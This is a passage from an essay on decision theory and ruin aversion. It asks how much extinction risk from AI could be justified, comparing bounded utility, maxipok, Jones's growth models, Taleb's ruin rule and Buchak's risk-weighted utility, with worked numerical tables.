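In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, with a weight that matches that result's probability in the standard theory. If a quantum event decided whether the AI project succeeded, humanity would survive in branches with 90% of the total weight, and something like Peters's parallel universes would exist.

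If the branches are real, Peters's advice shouldn't change. He objects in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* that people can't transfer resources between universes, and real branches can't share anything either. He argues that two systems that can never interact might as well not exist for each other. Maximizing expected value would also lead to the same choices, because the branch weights equal the probabilities used before.

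If the branches are real, that would matter to someone who wants only that humanity survive somewhere. That person could accept a 99% extinction risk for a small benefit, since humanity would be sure to survive in the remaining 1% of branches. But a drunk driver could make the same excuse, since the pedestrian survives in some branches, and in both cases people still die in the others.

Much of the risk from AI probably isn't quantum chance. Whether a training method tends to produce dangerous systems is largely a fact about the method, and the 10% reflects our uncertainty about that fact. If the method is lethal, it is lethal in nearly every branch where people use it. Distant duplicates of the Earth would be no safer, because people there would have the same evidence and would probably make the same mistake. For anyone who values gains and losses linearly, a million copies would multiply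 both by a million and leave the acceptable risk unchanged.

Civilizations unlike ours contribute to the background uncertainty in Tarsney's argument, because their fates needn't depend on our choice. Tarsney cites an estimate that the universe is at least 7.7 times as large as the part we can observe, and there is no known upper limit on its size. If it is infinite, its total value may be infinite whether or not humanity survives. Comparing the two outcomes then requires a theory of infinite value, and philosophers haven't agreed on one.

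## Is aversion to ruin just a curved or bounded utility function?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms let people choose their own utilities. Someone who dreads extinction far more than they want any benefit can therefore stay within expected utility theory, if some utility function can represent that dread.

### Survival as one, extinction as zero

Assign a utility of 1 to every future in which humanity survives and 0 to extinction. A policy with an extinction risk of q then has an expected utility of

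(1 − q) × 1 + q × 0 = 1 − q

If a utility function has only two values, one for ruin and a higher one for survival, the policy with the highest expected utility is the one with the lowest probability of ruin, q. Anyone who minimizes q is therefore already maximizing expected utility.

Few people would accept that function on reflection. It assigns equal utility to a thriving civilization and a starving one if both survive, and maximizing it would mean giving up every benefit of AI to cut the extinction risk by one in a trillion. Using welfare to break ties doesn't prevent that trade, and the resulting preferences violate continuity, so no ordinary utility function represents them.

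In 1952, the economist A. D. Roy proposed a similar rule for investors, called safety first, which is to minimize the chance that wealth ends up below some disaster level d. An investor who knows only a portfolio's mean μ and standard deviation σ can't calculate that chance, but it is at most σ²/(μ − d)² if μ is above d. Roy's investor minimizes this bound by picking the portfolio with the highest (μ − d)/σ.

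Suppose a steady portfolio has a mean of $60,000 and a standard deviation of $5,000, while a volatile one has a mean of $80,000 and a standard deviation of $20,000. If disaster means ending below $50,000, the steady portfolio scores 2 and the volatile one 1.5. If it means ending below $55,000, the scores are 1 and 1.25, so the volatile portfolio now ranks higher. The rule treats everything below the line as equally bad, so an investor who follows it and is already close to the line will gamble to get well above it.

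### Maximizing the chance of an acceptable outcome

Bostrom's advice to people who want to do good impartially has the same form. His principle, "maxipok", is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe can be either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Maxipok would therefore favour an AI project that carried a 50% risk of killing everyone if it removed a 60% chance that humanity would stagnate forever, even though stagnation would leave billions of people alive.

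Bostrom's argument for this principle in *Astronomical Waste* was meant for risk-neutral utilitarians, so it didn't rely on a special aversion to ruin. If nearly all acceptable futures are about equally valuable and nearly all others are worth close to nothing, the two-valued function is a good approximation to ordinary expected value.

MacAskill and his co-author Guive Assadi reject that condition, which they call Dichotomy, in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They split an action's effect on expected value into two parts:

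(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript x marks the action, and b marks doing nothing useful. Under maxipok, only the first term counts.

In MacAskill and Assadi's main example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction. A strong world government would remove the risk, but its authoritarian controls would make the future 5% less valuable forever. Removing the risk adds 1% of the future's value and the controls subtract 5%, so forming the government is a mistake, although under maxipok it would be the right choice. The extinction risk would have to exceed 5% to justify it. They think that advanced AI could make such a regime permanent, because digital enforcers could copy themselves exactly and check later versions against the originals.

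The second term could also be much larger than the first. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that, if it does, the future will be 10% as good as it could be. Removing all the risk would then gain 2% of the value of the best feasible future, while making the surviving futures as good as possible would gain 72%. He is less sure that anyone knows how to make those futures better, and considers this the strongest objection to prioritizing that work.

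Readers of *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that Bostrom had offered only a rule of thumb, which a single counterexample can't refute. One suggested that most ways of permanently missing the best futures would leave less than a tenth of the value, so they would already count as existential catastrophes and maxipok would oppose them. Another pointed out that rival governments might agree not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on what should replace the present one. These are good reasons to use maxipok in negotiations, but they don't justify using it in the world government example, where the loss is far too small to count as an existential catastrophe but still outweighs the gain in safety.

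A low ceiling on value would support Dichotomy, because almost any surviving future would come close to it. MacAskill and Assadi object that the ceiling would have to fall within a narrow range, low enough for most futures to get near it but high enough that the present world isn't near it already. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill add that most plausible moral views, with or without a ceiling, are "fussy" about what it takes to reach a near-best future.

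Utility may also have a ceiling but no matching floor. Ten times as many people in agony seems about ten times as bad, and humanity could reach roughly 10^22 star systems. If a very good society in one solar system is already close to the ceiling, filling every reachable system with suffering would be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best future is good. Even a tiny chance of that would make human survival bad in expectation, so someone with this utility function might welcome extinction.

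### What a ceiling implies about risk

Most people who are averse to ruin would trade some risk for a large enough benefit. Let extinction have a utility of 0, the present u and the best possible future U. A gamble that leads to the best future with probability 1 − δ and to extinction with probability δ has an expected utility of (1 − δ)U. It is worth taking if this is at least u, or

δ ≤ 1 − u/U

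With the two-valued function, u and U are both 1, and the limit is zero. If there is no ceiling, U can grow without bound, and the limit approaches 100%.

Now let c be consumption per person, with today's level set at 1, and let utility be 7 − 1/c. Utility today is 6, and even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. No increase in consumption can therefore justify an extinction risk above 1 in 7, or 14.3%.

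The following table compares this function with two others that Jones uses, one logarithmic and one more sharply curved.

| Consumption after AI | Highest risk with 6 + ln c | Highest risk with 7 − 1/c | Highest risk with 6.5 − 1/(2c²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 10% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| 10 times today's | 28% | 13.0% | 7.6% |
| 55 times today's | 40% | 14.1% | 7.7% |
| Infinite | Anything below 100% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

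All three functions have the same value and slope at today's consumption, so they give nearly the same results for small gambles. Under each, a risk of death of roughly 1 in 600 is acceptable for 1% more consumption. The results differ for gains far larger than anyone has had the chance to choose, which are the gains at issue with AI. Evidence about how people trade wages for safety at work can't easily show which function is right.

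### Jones's "AI Dilemma"

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) uses these functions to ask how much extinction risk faster growth could justify. He starts from an estimate that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption of $40,000. The risk-aversion coefficient, γ, is 1 for the logarithmic function, 2 for 7 − 1/c and 3 for the most sharply curved function.

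In his simpler model, society decides how many years, T, to run an AI that raises growth to a yearly rate g but has an extinction risk of δ per year. All the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and any survivors keep the higher consumption forever. Society chooses T to maximize

e^(−δT) × u(e^(gT))

The first factor is the chance of survival and the second is the utility of consumption after T years of growth. Population and the discount rate multiply the whole expression, so they don't affect the choice. Here the gains last as long as the lives at stake, so a longer future makes both more valuable. In the earlier examples, a longer future lowered the acceptable risk because a one-time benefit of 5v was weighed against the entire future.

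At a growth rate of 10% and a risk of 1%, another year of AI raises consumption by 10%. It also loses 1% of a year of life, which is worth 6% of annual consumption at first. As people get richer, their lives become more valuable relative to their consumption, and they should stop once a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. With logarithmic utility, that ratio is 6 + ln c, where c is consumption relative to its starting level, and it reaches 10 only when consumption has risen 55-fold. With the utility function 7 − 1/c, the ratio is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 after consumption rises by just 57%.

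| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of running the AI | Final consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

The society with logarithmic utility accepts a 33% chance of extinction for a fairly small improvement in expected utility, from 6 to about 6.7. Its choice also depends heavily on the assumed yearly risk. If that risk is 2% instead of 1%, a society should stop running the AI when a year of life is worth five times a year's consumption. A year of life is already worth six times as much, so none of the three societies should run the AI. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up", so the 33% is not a recommendation.

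Poorer people may reasonably want to take more risk. If running the AI carries a 2% yearly risk, which the average American should refuse, someone with a γ of 2 and half the average consumption should still run it for about five years, accepting a 10% total risk for 71% more consumption. A single acceptable risk for humanity therefore hides a conflict between people who need the growth and people who already have enough.

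Jones also considers a single decision about an AI with a one-time extinction risk. Without it, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With it, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately. In some cases, the AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. These are the highest risks worth taking:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
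|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

For a γ of 2, infinite consumption justifies a risk of at most 7.1%, half the 1 in 7 calculated above. That calculation held utility without AI at its present level of 6, but economic growth would raise its average, after discounting, to 6.5. The limit is therefore 1 − 6.5/7, or 1 in 14.

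### Why longer lives change the answer

The ceiling in these functions applies to consumption in a given year, not to the number of years people live. Jones says mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". In later slides, Jones (2025) says that each person dies either from cancer or from AI, and that only the total risk matters.

Two kinds of caution look identical when AI's only benefit is more consumption, but they differ when AI could also extend life. Someone who refuses a 10% extinction risk because they already have enough money should accept it if AI would double their lifespan, while someone who wants above all to avoid extinction should still refuse. A bounded utility of consumption therefore explains the first person's caution but not the second's.

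Giving more weight to the future strengthens the effect of longer lives. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the limit for infinite consumption alone falls from 7.1% to 3.1% at a γ of 2, as one would expect with more future at stake. With longer lives as well, the limit rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, partly because the model keeps the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths mean faster population growth forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling lifespans doubles the population, and a utilitarian should accept a risk of up to 50%.

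These limits also assume that the risky AI is the only way to get longer lives. If we ignore consumption and use the original discount rate, halving mortality immediately justifies an extinction risk of up to 25% compared with never halving it. If a safer route would bring the same improvement in 20 years, the limit falls to about 8%. Jones acknowledges that waiting for the risk to fall may be best. He also notes that his model treats a certain loss of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, which many people would reject.

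### The Faust parameter

Aaronson's Faust parameter is the same kind of limit, but the prize is the answers to humanity's greatest questions. His figure is 2%, which makes u/U 0.98, so the answers would raise the utility of the future by about 2%. On the 7 − 1/c scale, 14% more consumption for everybody would raise utility by the same amount.

Some readers took Aaronson's Faust parameter of 2% as his estimate of the danger from AI. He replied in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that he had never said so, though he gave about the same probability that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. Either number could change without the other, because the Faust parameter describes his preferences and the estimate describes his expectations.

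Aaronson also gave a similar or higher probability that the race would play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured continuing "with extreme caution". If the two probabilities are equal, the extinctions that AI causes and prevents cancel out, so even someone with the two-valued utility function should be roughly indifferent. The answers to the great questions would then be an additional benefit.

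### Where extinction sits on the scale

The Kelly rule forbids any risk of losing everything because the logarithm of zero wealth is minus infinity. Jones's society also has logarithmic utility, but it accepts a 1 in 3 chance of extinction because extinction is given a finite utility.

With logarithmic utility, extinction has a utility of minus infinity if it means zero consumption, just as losing all one's wealth does in the Kelly rule. Jones instead treats death as a separate state with a utility of zero. He measures consumption relative to today's level and adds 6 to its logarithm, so life today has a utility of 6. Extinction is then as bad as living on e^(−6) times today's consumption, or about $99 a year.

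Neither choice follows from the shape of the curve for people who are alive. Let G be the utility gained if AI goes well and E the utility lost if everyone dies, both measured from the present. The gamble is worth taking if

δ ≤ G/(G + E)

With logarithmic utility, a 55-fold rise in consumption gives a G of 4. The limit is then 40% if E is 6, about 6% if E is 60, and zero if E is infinite. Caution can therefore come from a ceiling that keeps G small or from a judgment that E is large, and only the ceiling requires gains to lose their value.

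Jones estimates E from what Americans pay to reduce their own risk of death. That may be a good measure of what each person loses by dying, but it leaves out anything that matters about humanity's survival beyond the lives of its members, such as Parfit's example of future science and art. Someone who cares about such things should use a larger E, even if they are willing to take risks with their own life.

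Taken literally, the more sharply curved functions also imply that life below a certain level of consumption is worse than death. Utility reaches zero at about $5,700 a year when γ is 2 and at about $11,100 when γ is 3, yet billions of people live on less than that and clearly value their lives. The functions fit American consumption and may be wrong far below it. But if a curve is unreliable at a quarter of today's consumption, it is hard to trust it at 55 times today's.

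### The price of a ceiling

Utility functions with ceilings have a more general problem. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with a probability of 99.9%. He then repeats the offer, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every exchange looks worth accepting. After 50,000 of them, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, so the person almost certainly dies that night.

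A theory that recommends every exchange is reckless, because it recommends giving up a guaranteed good, however large, for an arbitrarily small chance of something better. A theory that permits stopping is timid, because at some point no increase in the prize makes up for a tiny drop in its probability. The only way to avoid both is to give up transitivity. Expected utility theory is reckless if the utility function has no ceiling and timid if it has one. The leading risk-weighted theory is also reckless unless utility has a ceiling.

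A civilization with the utility function 7 − 1/c accepts less extinction risk as it gets richer. At ten times today's consumption, its utility is 6.9, and no further gain justifies an extinction risk above 1.4%. At a thousand times, the limit is 0.014%. This seems reasonable for consumption, since people that rich have little left to buy, but a ceiling on the value of good lives is much harder to accept.

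Suppose the utility of a future with N billion good lives is N/(N + 100). The first 100 billion lives add 0.5, the next 100 billion add 0.17 and the 100 billion after that add 0.08. Each life in the last group counts for only a sixth as much as each life in the first, which is unacceptable on the total view because the people in both groups enjoy their lives equally.

The ceiling also makes the value of present choices depend on lives that nobody can affect. If humanity can expect 100 billion future lives and AI will either double that number or end it, this function allows a risk of up to 25%. Roughly 100 billion people have already lived and died. If their lives count towards the total and were equally good, the limit rises to 33%. If there are also 10 trillion good lives on distant planets, it rises to 49.5%, almost the 50% that ordinary expected value allows. MacAskill and Assadi make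 the general point that if our choices can change the total only slightly, any smooth utility function is almost a straight line over the range we can affect. Someone who relies on a ceiling to justify caution about AI therefore has to assume that the universe contains little else of value, or explain why the rest shouldn't count.

Beckstead and Thomas use two coin tosses to show how much caution a ceiling can require. The first gives 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10^10 years is close enough to the ceiling, the extra second of misery outweighs the extra happy years, so the first toss is better.

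A utility function with a ceiling can also still favor long shots. In another of their examples, the people of a utopia have good records of a happy past but can't rule out a conspiracy theory that their ancestors hid terrible suffering. If the records are accurate, the world is already near the ceiling, and helping everyone alive adds almost no utility. A policy that helps a few people only if the conspiracy theory is true may therefore have higher expected utility than one that helps everyone only if the records are accurate.

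Unbounded utility has consequences that are at least as strange. In the St. Petersburg game, a person with unbounded utility can value a ticket more than any prize it could win, so they would trade whatever they won for a new ticket. Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless theories have a similar problem even outside expected utility theory, unless they violate the principle that an option is at least as good overall if its outcome is at least as good in every case.

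An infinite payoff makes recklessness more extreme. Under a reckless theory, even a tiny chance of a large enough finite future is better than any guaranteed finite future, and the same chance of an infinite future is better still. If building AI had any chance of leading to infinitely many happy lives, and refusing to build it guaranteed a wonderful but finite future, the theory would imply that we should build it at any extinction risk short of certainty.

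## Are there forms of ruin aversion that no utility function can express?

Taleb and colleagues rely on an infinite loss when they argue that cost-benefit analysis fails for ruin. If they are right, no utility function with finite values can express their rule, however sharply it curves. An infinite loss can make almost any gamble on AI look unacceptable, just as an infinite payoff can make almost any look worthwhile. The philosopher Lara Buchak departs from expected utility in another way, by letting people give the worst outcomes extra weight on top of how bad those outcomes are.

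### An infinite loss

Taleb and colleagues measure harm as the total destruction over time. If the destruction lasts forever, the total is infinite, so the expected harm is infinite at any probability above zero. Since they take the possible gains to be "necessarily finite", no benefit can make up for a risk of ruin. They apply this only to harm that could spread through a whole system, such as the global ecosystem. For local dangers, including those from small amounts of nuclear energy, they use ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

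This treats permanent losses and gains differently. If AI made everyone better off forever, adding up the benefit over the same endless period would also give infinity, and infinity minus infinity is undefined. Permanence alone also doesn't make the loss infinite, since humanity would probably have died out eventually.

Treating extinction as an infinite loss would also give every option with any risk of extinction the same infinite expected loss, so a laboratory with a 10% risk of causing extinction would rank no worse than one with a 0.001% risk. A ban on AI would rank no better than either, because asteroids and engineered pandemics would still pose some risk of extinction.

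Taleb and colleagues reply that some risks are practically zero, since life on Earth has survived three billion years of natural variation. But with a yearly risk of one in a billion, life would still have had about a 5% chance of surviving that long, so the record can't firmly rule out a risk of that size. If ruin counts as infinitely bad, even a one-in-a-billion risk of it has an infinite expected loss. Rounding small risks down to zero requires a cutoff, and that cutoff determines which actions are allowed. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that probability and consequence "should be multiplied together", which helps people choose only if the consequences are finite.

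They also argue that anyone who accepts a small risk of ruin once has the same reason to accept it again, so people should treat any genuine risk of ruin as inevitable. But if the risk is one in 10,000 per exposure, the chance of ruin reaches 50% only after about 6,900 exposures. After five exposures the chance is about 0.05%, so treating ruin as inevitable overstates the risk by a factor of 2,000.

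### Survival before everything else

A defender of the strict ruin rule can drop the infinite loss and instead give survival absolute priority. They would compare each option's chance of extinction, and consider other benefits only if those chances were equal. This rule does rank the option with a 0.001% risk above the one with a 10% risk.

No ordinary utility function can represent it, because it breaks the continuity axiom. Let f be the utility of a flourishing future with AI, s the utility of a status quo with no extinction risk, and e the utility of extinction, with f greater than s. Absolute priority requires

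(1 − δ)f + δe < s

for every extinction risk δ above zero. But as δ shrinks, the left side gets as close as we like to f, which is greater than s, so the inequality must fail for some small enough δ. Representing the rule takes two numbers for each option, the chance of survival and the expected welfare, compared in that order like the letters of a word in a dictionary.

In practice, every option carries some risk of extinction, and two policies will almost never carry exactly the same risk. The rule therefore almost always chooses the policy with the lowest risk of extinction, regardless of welfare. A utility function that assigns 1 to survival and 0 to extinction would make the same choice. The only part of the rule that no utility function can express is how it breaks exact ties.

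Ruin minimisation would also require people to build any AI system that removed more extinction risk than it added, even if it made everybody poorer. Taleb and colleagues would resist this conclusion, because they expect interventions against a threat to create new dangers and prefer to remove its cause. Their objection is a claim about how often interventions backfire, which someone who maximises expected value could also accept.

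Many people would prefer a fixed limit, such as choosing the most beneficial project whose extinction risk is at most 1%. This rule also departs from expected utility, but by breaking the independence axiom. Officials who follow it must reject a very beneficial project with a 1.5% risk. But the limit allows them to toss a coin and build the project only on heads, since the total risk is then 0.75%. If the coin lands heads, the risk of building is 1.5% again, so they must reject the project after all.

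Philosophers can reasonably disagree about whether breaking continuity is irrational. One argument that it is irrational is that giving absolute priority to avoiding extinction requires extreme trades. If the future contains 100 billion lives, a one in a trillion risk of extinction means an expected loss of a tenth of a life, yet the rule would let a million people die to avoid that risk. People also accept a tiny risk of death for a trivial benefit when they cross a road to buy coffee. Taleb and colleagues call the comparison between personal risks and risks to civilization an "inappropriate ego trip", since one pedestrian's death doesn't spread to everyone else. That is a good reason to think extinction is far worse than one death, but it only supports giving extinction risk a very large but finite weight.

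The opposite answer is that consistency requires transitivity but not continuity. Someone with circular preferences might accept a series of trades that each look like an improvement and end up worse off than when they started. This can't happen to someone who values survival more than any amount of anything else, because their ranking is complete and transitive and satisfies independence.

The second answer seems right about consistency, so critics of absolute priority have to challenge it on moral grounds. They can point out that treating extinction as a large but finite loss gives almost the same protection. If extinction is a billion times as bad as a project's benefit is good, the highest acceptable risk is about one in a billion.

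### Giving the worst outcomes more weight

Expected utility theory explains caution by the shape of the utility function. Buchak thinks people can also reasonably care more about what happens if things go badly than if they go well. Buchak (2023) illustrates this in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* with a trip to the beach. The trip has a 20% chance of cold weather (utility 2), a 40% chance of warm weather (utility 3) and a 40% chance of hot weather (utility 6).

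The trip has an expected utility of 4. It gives at least 2 for certain, an 80% chance of 1 more, and a 40% chance of a further 3. In Buchak's theory, a person can give the uncertain gains less weight than their probabilities. If they square the probabilities, the trip is worth 2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3, or 3.12.

In general, with the outcomes ordered from worst to best, the risk-weighted expected utility is

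REU = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

Here u₁ is the utility of the worst outcome, pⱼ is the chance of getting at least uⱼ, and the function r describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the person values a gamble at the expected utility of the worse of two independent tries, because pⱼ² is the chance that both tries give at least uⱼ.

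Suppose extinction has a utility of 0, today's world 1 and a world twice as good 2. Under squared weighting, a gamble with a chance p of doubling the world's value, and extinction otherwise, is worth 2p². That is at least as good as today's world only if p is at least 70.7%, whereas expected value favours the gamble at any chance above 50%. Somebody with squared weighting would refuse one round of Cowen's 51/49 game, worth 0.52 to them, but accept a round at 90/10, worth 1.62.

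A concave utility function that assigns a utility of 1.41 to the doubled world would produce the same 71% limit. The theories give different answers when the gamble might never become available. Suppose a laboratory has a 2% chance of ever being able to build its AI system, and otherwise the world stays as it is. The limit remains 71% for someone who maximizes expected utility. Someone with squared weighting who had to approve the project in advance would refuse even if the system had a 99% chance of success. When they are otherwise almost sure of keeping today's world, a small chance of extinction counts roughly double for them, while a small chance of a better world counts for almost nothing. The same person would approve the system if the laboratory became able to build it, so their advance refusal would conflict with their later decision, a pattern that no utility function can produce.

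Supporters of expected utility sometimes explain such examples by counting feelings as part of the outcomes. A reader commenting on *Longtermism risk and extinction*, an online essay by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, did this for a birdwatcher choosing between two reserves. She is certain to see 49 new species at one, and has an even chance of seeing 100 or none at the other. If she would bitterly regret seeing none, expected utility can also favour the safe reserve. But this explanation doesn't work for extinction, which leaves nobody to regret the choice.

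Buchak's theory is much less strict than a ruin rule. If success would make the future 100 times as valuable, squared weighting allows the gamble even at a 90% risk of extinction. In Cowen's repeated game at 90/10 odds, each extra round multiplies the value of the whole series by 1.62, so a person with squared weighting should still commit to all 200 rounds despite being almost certain to lose everything.

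### Many choices and a last choice

Squared weighting also explains the choices of Samuelson's colleague, who refused an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100 but wanted 100 such bets. If his utility is linear in money, a single bet is worth −$25 to him, while 100 are worth more than $4,000. Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, points out that he would then accept any series of three or more bets.

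Thoma turns this apparent success into an objection. Everyone faces a long series of risky choices, such as how to invest and how to get to work. If people plan for the whole series and stick to the plan, which philosophers call resolute choice, they should treat each small bet as part of that series. They would then accept the small bets that Buchak's theory was supposed to let them refuse, and behave almost like expected utility maximizers. If they may instead consider their choices one at a time or in any groups they like, the theory allows almost any pattern of behaviour and no longer describes a steady attitude to risk.

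Thoma makes this argument only for small stakes. In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson proves that, under fairly mild conditions, risk-weighted utility ranks two options with different expected values the same way expected value does if enough other risky decisions follow. But however many decisions follow, the stakes of the first can be high enough that the two theories rank its options differently. Wilkinson's example is a political leader deciding whether to start a war.

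Extinction fits the convergence argument even less well, because the proof assumes that the same later decisions follow both options. If a gamble on AI ends in extinction, no later decisions follow to balance the loss. In a double-or-nothing game with a chance p of winning each round, n rounds are worth (2p)ⁿ times the stake by expected value and (2p²)ⁿ times the stake by squared weighting. If p is 60%, one round is worth 1.2 by expected value and 0.72 by squared weighting. Ten rounds are worth 6.2 and 0.04, so repetition widens the gap between the two methods.

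People who reject resolute choice have another reason to expect the theories to disagree. They would assess a final decision by itself, as Wilkinson notes about choices near the end of a person's life, and a decision that could end humanity may be final for everyone. Large uncertainty about value elsewhere in the universe could still make the theories agree, as in Tarsney's argument, but we can't rely on a long series of human decisions to do so.

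### When extinction isn't the worst outcome

Buchak compares three ways of spending money that each raise expected utility by 1. "Existential insurance" makes a terrible event, with a utility of −100, one percentage point less likely. An "existential lottery" ticket makes a wonderful event, with a utility of 100, one percentage point more likely. Steady aid adds a little over 1 to the ordinary case, which otherwise has a utility of 0.

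If the terrible and wonderful events each start with a probability of 5%, squared weighting makes the insurance worth 1.91, steady aid 1.00 and the lottery ticket 0.11. Risk aversion therefore seems to favour preventing extinction. Buchak similarly concluded in a 2019 lecture that we should try to avert extinction before improving the health of people alive today, but improve their health before trying to make a wonderful distant future more likely (summarized in Pettigrew 2022, *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*).

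The result depends on extinction being the worst thing that could happen. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, adds a future in which humanity survives for a billion years in misery, perhaps enslaved by a small oligarchy:

| Future | Utility | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | About 99% |
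| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

A donor could fund work that makes extinction slightly less likely, fund work that makes it slightly more likely, or do nothing. In the model, reducing the risk of extinction raises the chances of the other three futures in proportion to how likely each already is. This adds 100 times as much probability to the long happy future as to the long miserable one, so expected utility strongly favours funding the work that reduces the risk.

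Pettigrew then applies Buchak's theory with r(p) = p^k. If k is above 1.5, the ranking reverses, so that making extinction more likely comes out best and preventing it worst. A k of 1.5 represents only moderate caution, since a birdwatcher with that attitude would be indifferent between seeing 35 new species for certain and an even chance of seeing 100 or none. When k is 2, the long miserable future gets 2,000 times the weight of the long happy one, although it is 100 times less likely.

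The ranking depends heavily on guesses about the distant future. If the probability of the long miserable future were one in a billion instead of one in ten million, squared weighting would again favour preventing extinction. Pettigrew leaves open whether the argument should change anybody's behaviour, and expects many readers to take it as a reason to reject its assumptions about value or morality. Someone who cares about humanity's survival for its own sake, for example, would assign extinction a much lower value.

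The problem may also apply to people who aren't personally averse to risk. Pettigrew describes eight mountaineers roped together, whose leader must decide, without asking the others, whether to climb a dangerous section. Five would want to go on and three would want to turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because anyone who might cause serious harm to others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. If that is right, a government deciding about AI would need to be more cautious than the average citizen. But it would still have to decide whether extinction or a permanent dystopia was the worst outcome before it knew what that caution required.

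### Wanting to make a difference

Caution can also concern the effect of one's own actions rather than the state of the world. Laura Duffy's report for Rethink Priorities, *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023), compares three kinds of risk aversion. The first gives priority to avoiding the worst states of the world, and Duffy models it with Buchak's theory. The second is aversion to spending money that achieves nothing or causes harm. The third is aversion to ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.

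Duffy applied these attitudes to several charitable projects, including two hypothetical ones to reduce existential risk. The riskier one could do more good but is more likely to do nothing or make matters worse. The scores below give the order of magnitude of the benefit per $1,000, so a score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of benefit, and a negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. Scores are best compared within a column because the units can differ between columns.

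| Project | Risk-neutral | Avoiding the worst | Avoiding the worst and ambiguity | Avoiding making no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier existential risk project | 5 | 4 | −4 | −5 |
| Safer existential risk project | 4 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Campaigns against cages for hens | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These figures assume moderate risk aversion and effects of the existential risk projects that last 10,000 to 100,000 years. The third column of scores also assumes high ambiguity aversion. If the effects last only 100 to 1,000 years, the safer project scores 2, 1, 1 and −1, below the hen campaigns in every column.

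In Duffy's model, both existential risk projects still rank highest for someone who wants to avoid the worst outcomes. Pettigrew's reversal doesn't appear because the model doesn't include a long miserable future. Adding strong ambiguity aversion hardly affects the safer project but makes the riskier one worse than doing nothing, because that project might raise the risk it was meant to reduce.

Even fairly mild aversion to making no difference counts against both projects. By expected value, a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people is as good as saving ten for certain. Duffy finds that someone who would need at least a 3% chance to prefer the gamble shouldn't fund any of the existential risk projects in the model.

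This last attitude makes some sense for a donor who wants to know that their money helped somebody, but it is a poor guide for a group. If 300 independent projects each had a 1% chance of preventing a catastrophe, there would be a 95% chance that at least one would succeed. But if every donor funded only projects that would probably make a difference, none of the 300 would be funded.

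## Do ruin rules protect against bad estimates of small probabilities?

People who accept expected value as the right standard may still do better by following a ruin rule. They have only estimates of the true probabilities, and an estimate of one in a million can be wrong by a factor of 100 without anyone noticing. On this defence, a ruin rule, like a speed limit, is worth having if people who follow it get better results than people who judge each case for themselves.

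### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A risk assessment gives the probability of a disaster on the condition that its own argument is sound, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out. Let X be the disaster and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a model gives an extinction risk of one in a million for a new AI system, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, in which case the risk is 1%. The possibility of error adds 1% of 1%, or 100 in a million, so the total risk is about 101 in a million, roughly a hundred times the model's figure. Refining the model until it gives one in a billion would barely lower the total, because nearly all the risk comes from the chance that the model is wrong.

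A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding and copying. Physicists make serious mistakes too. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

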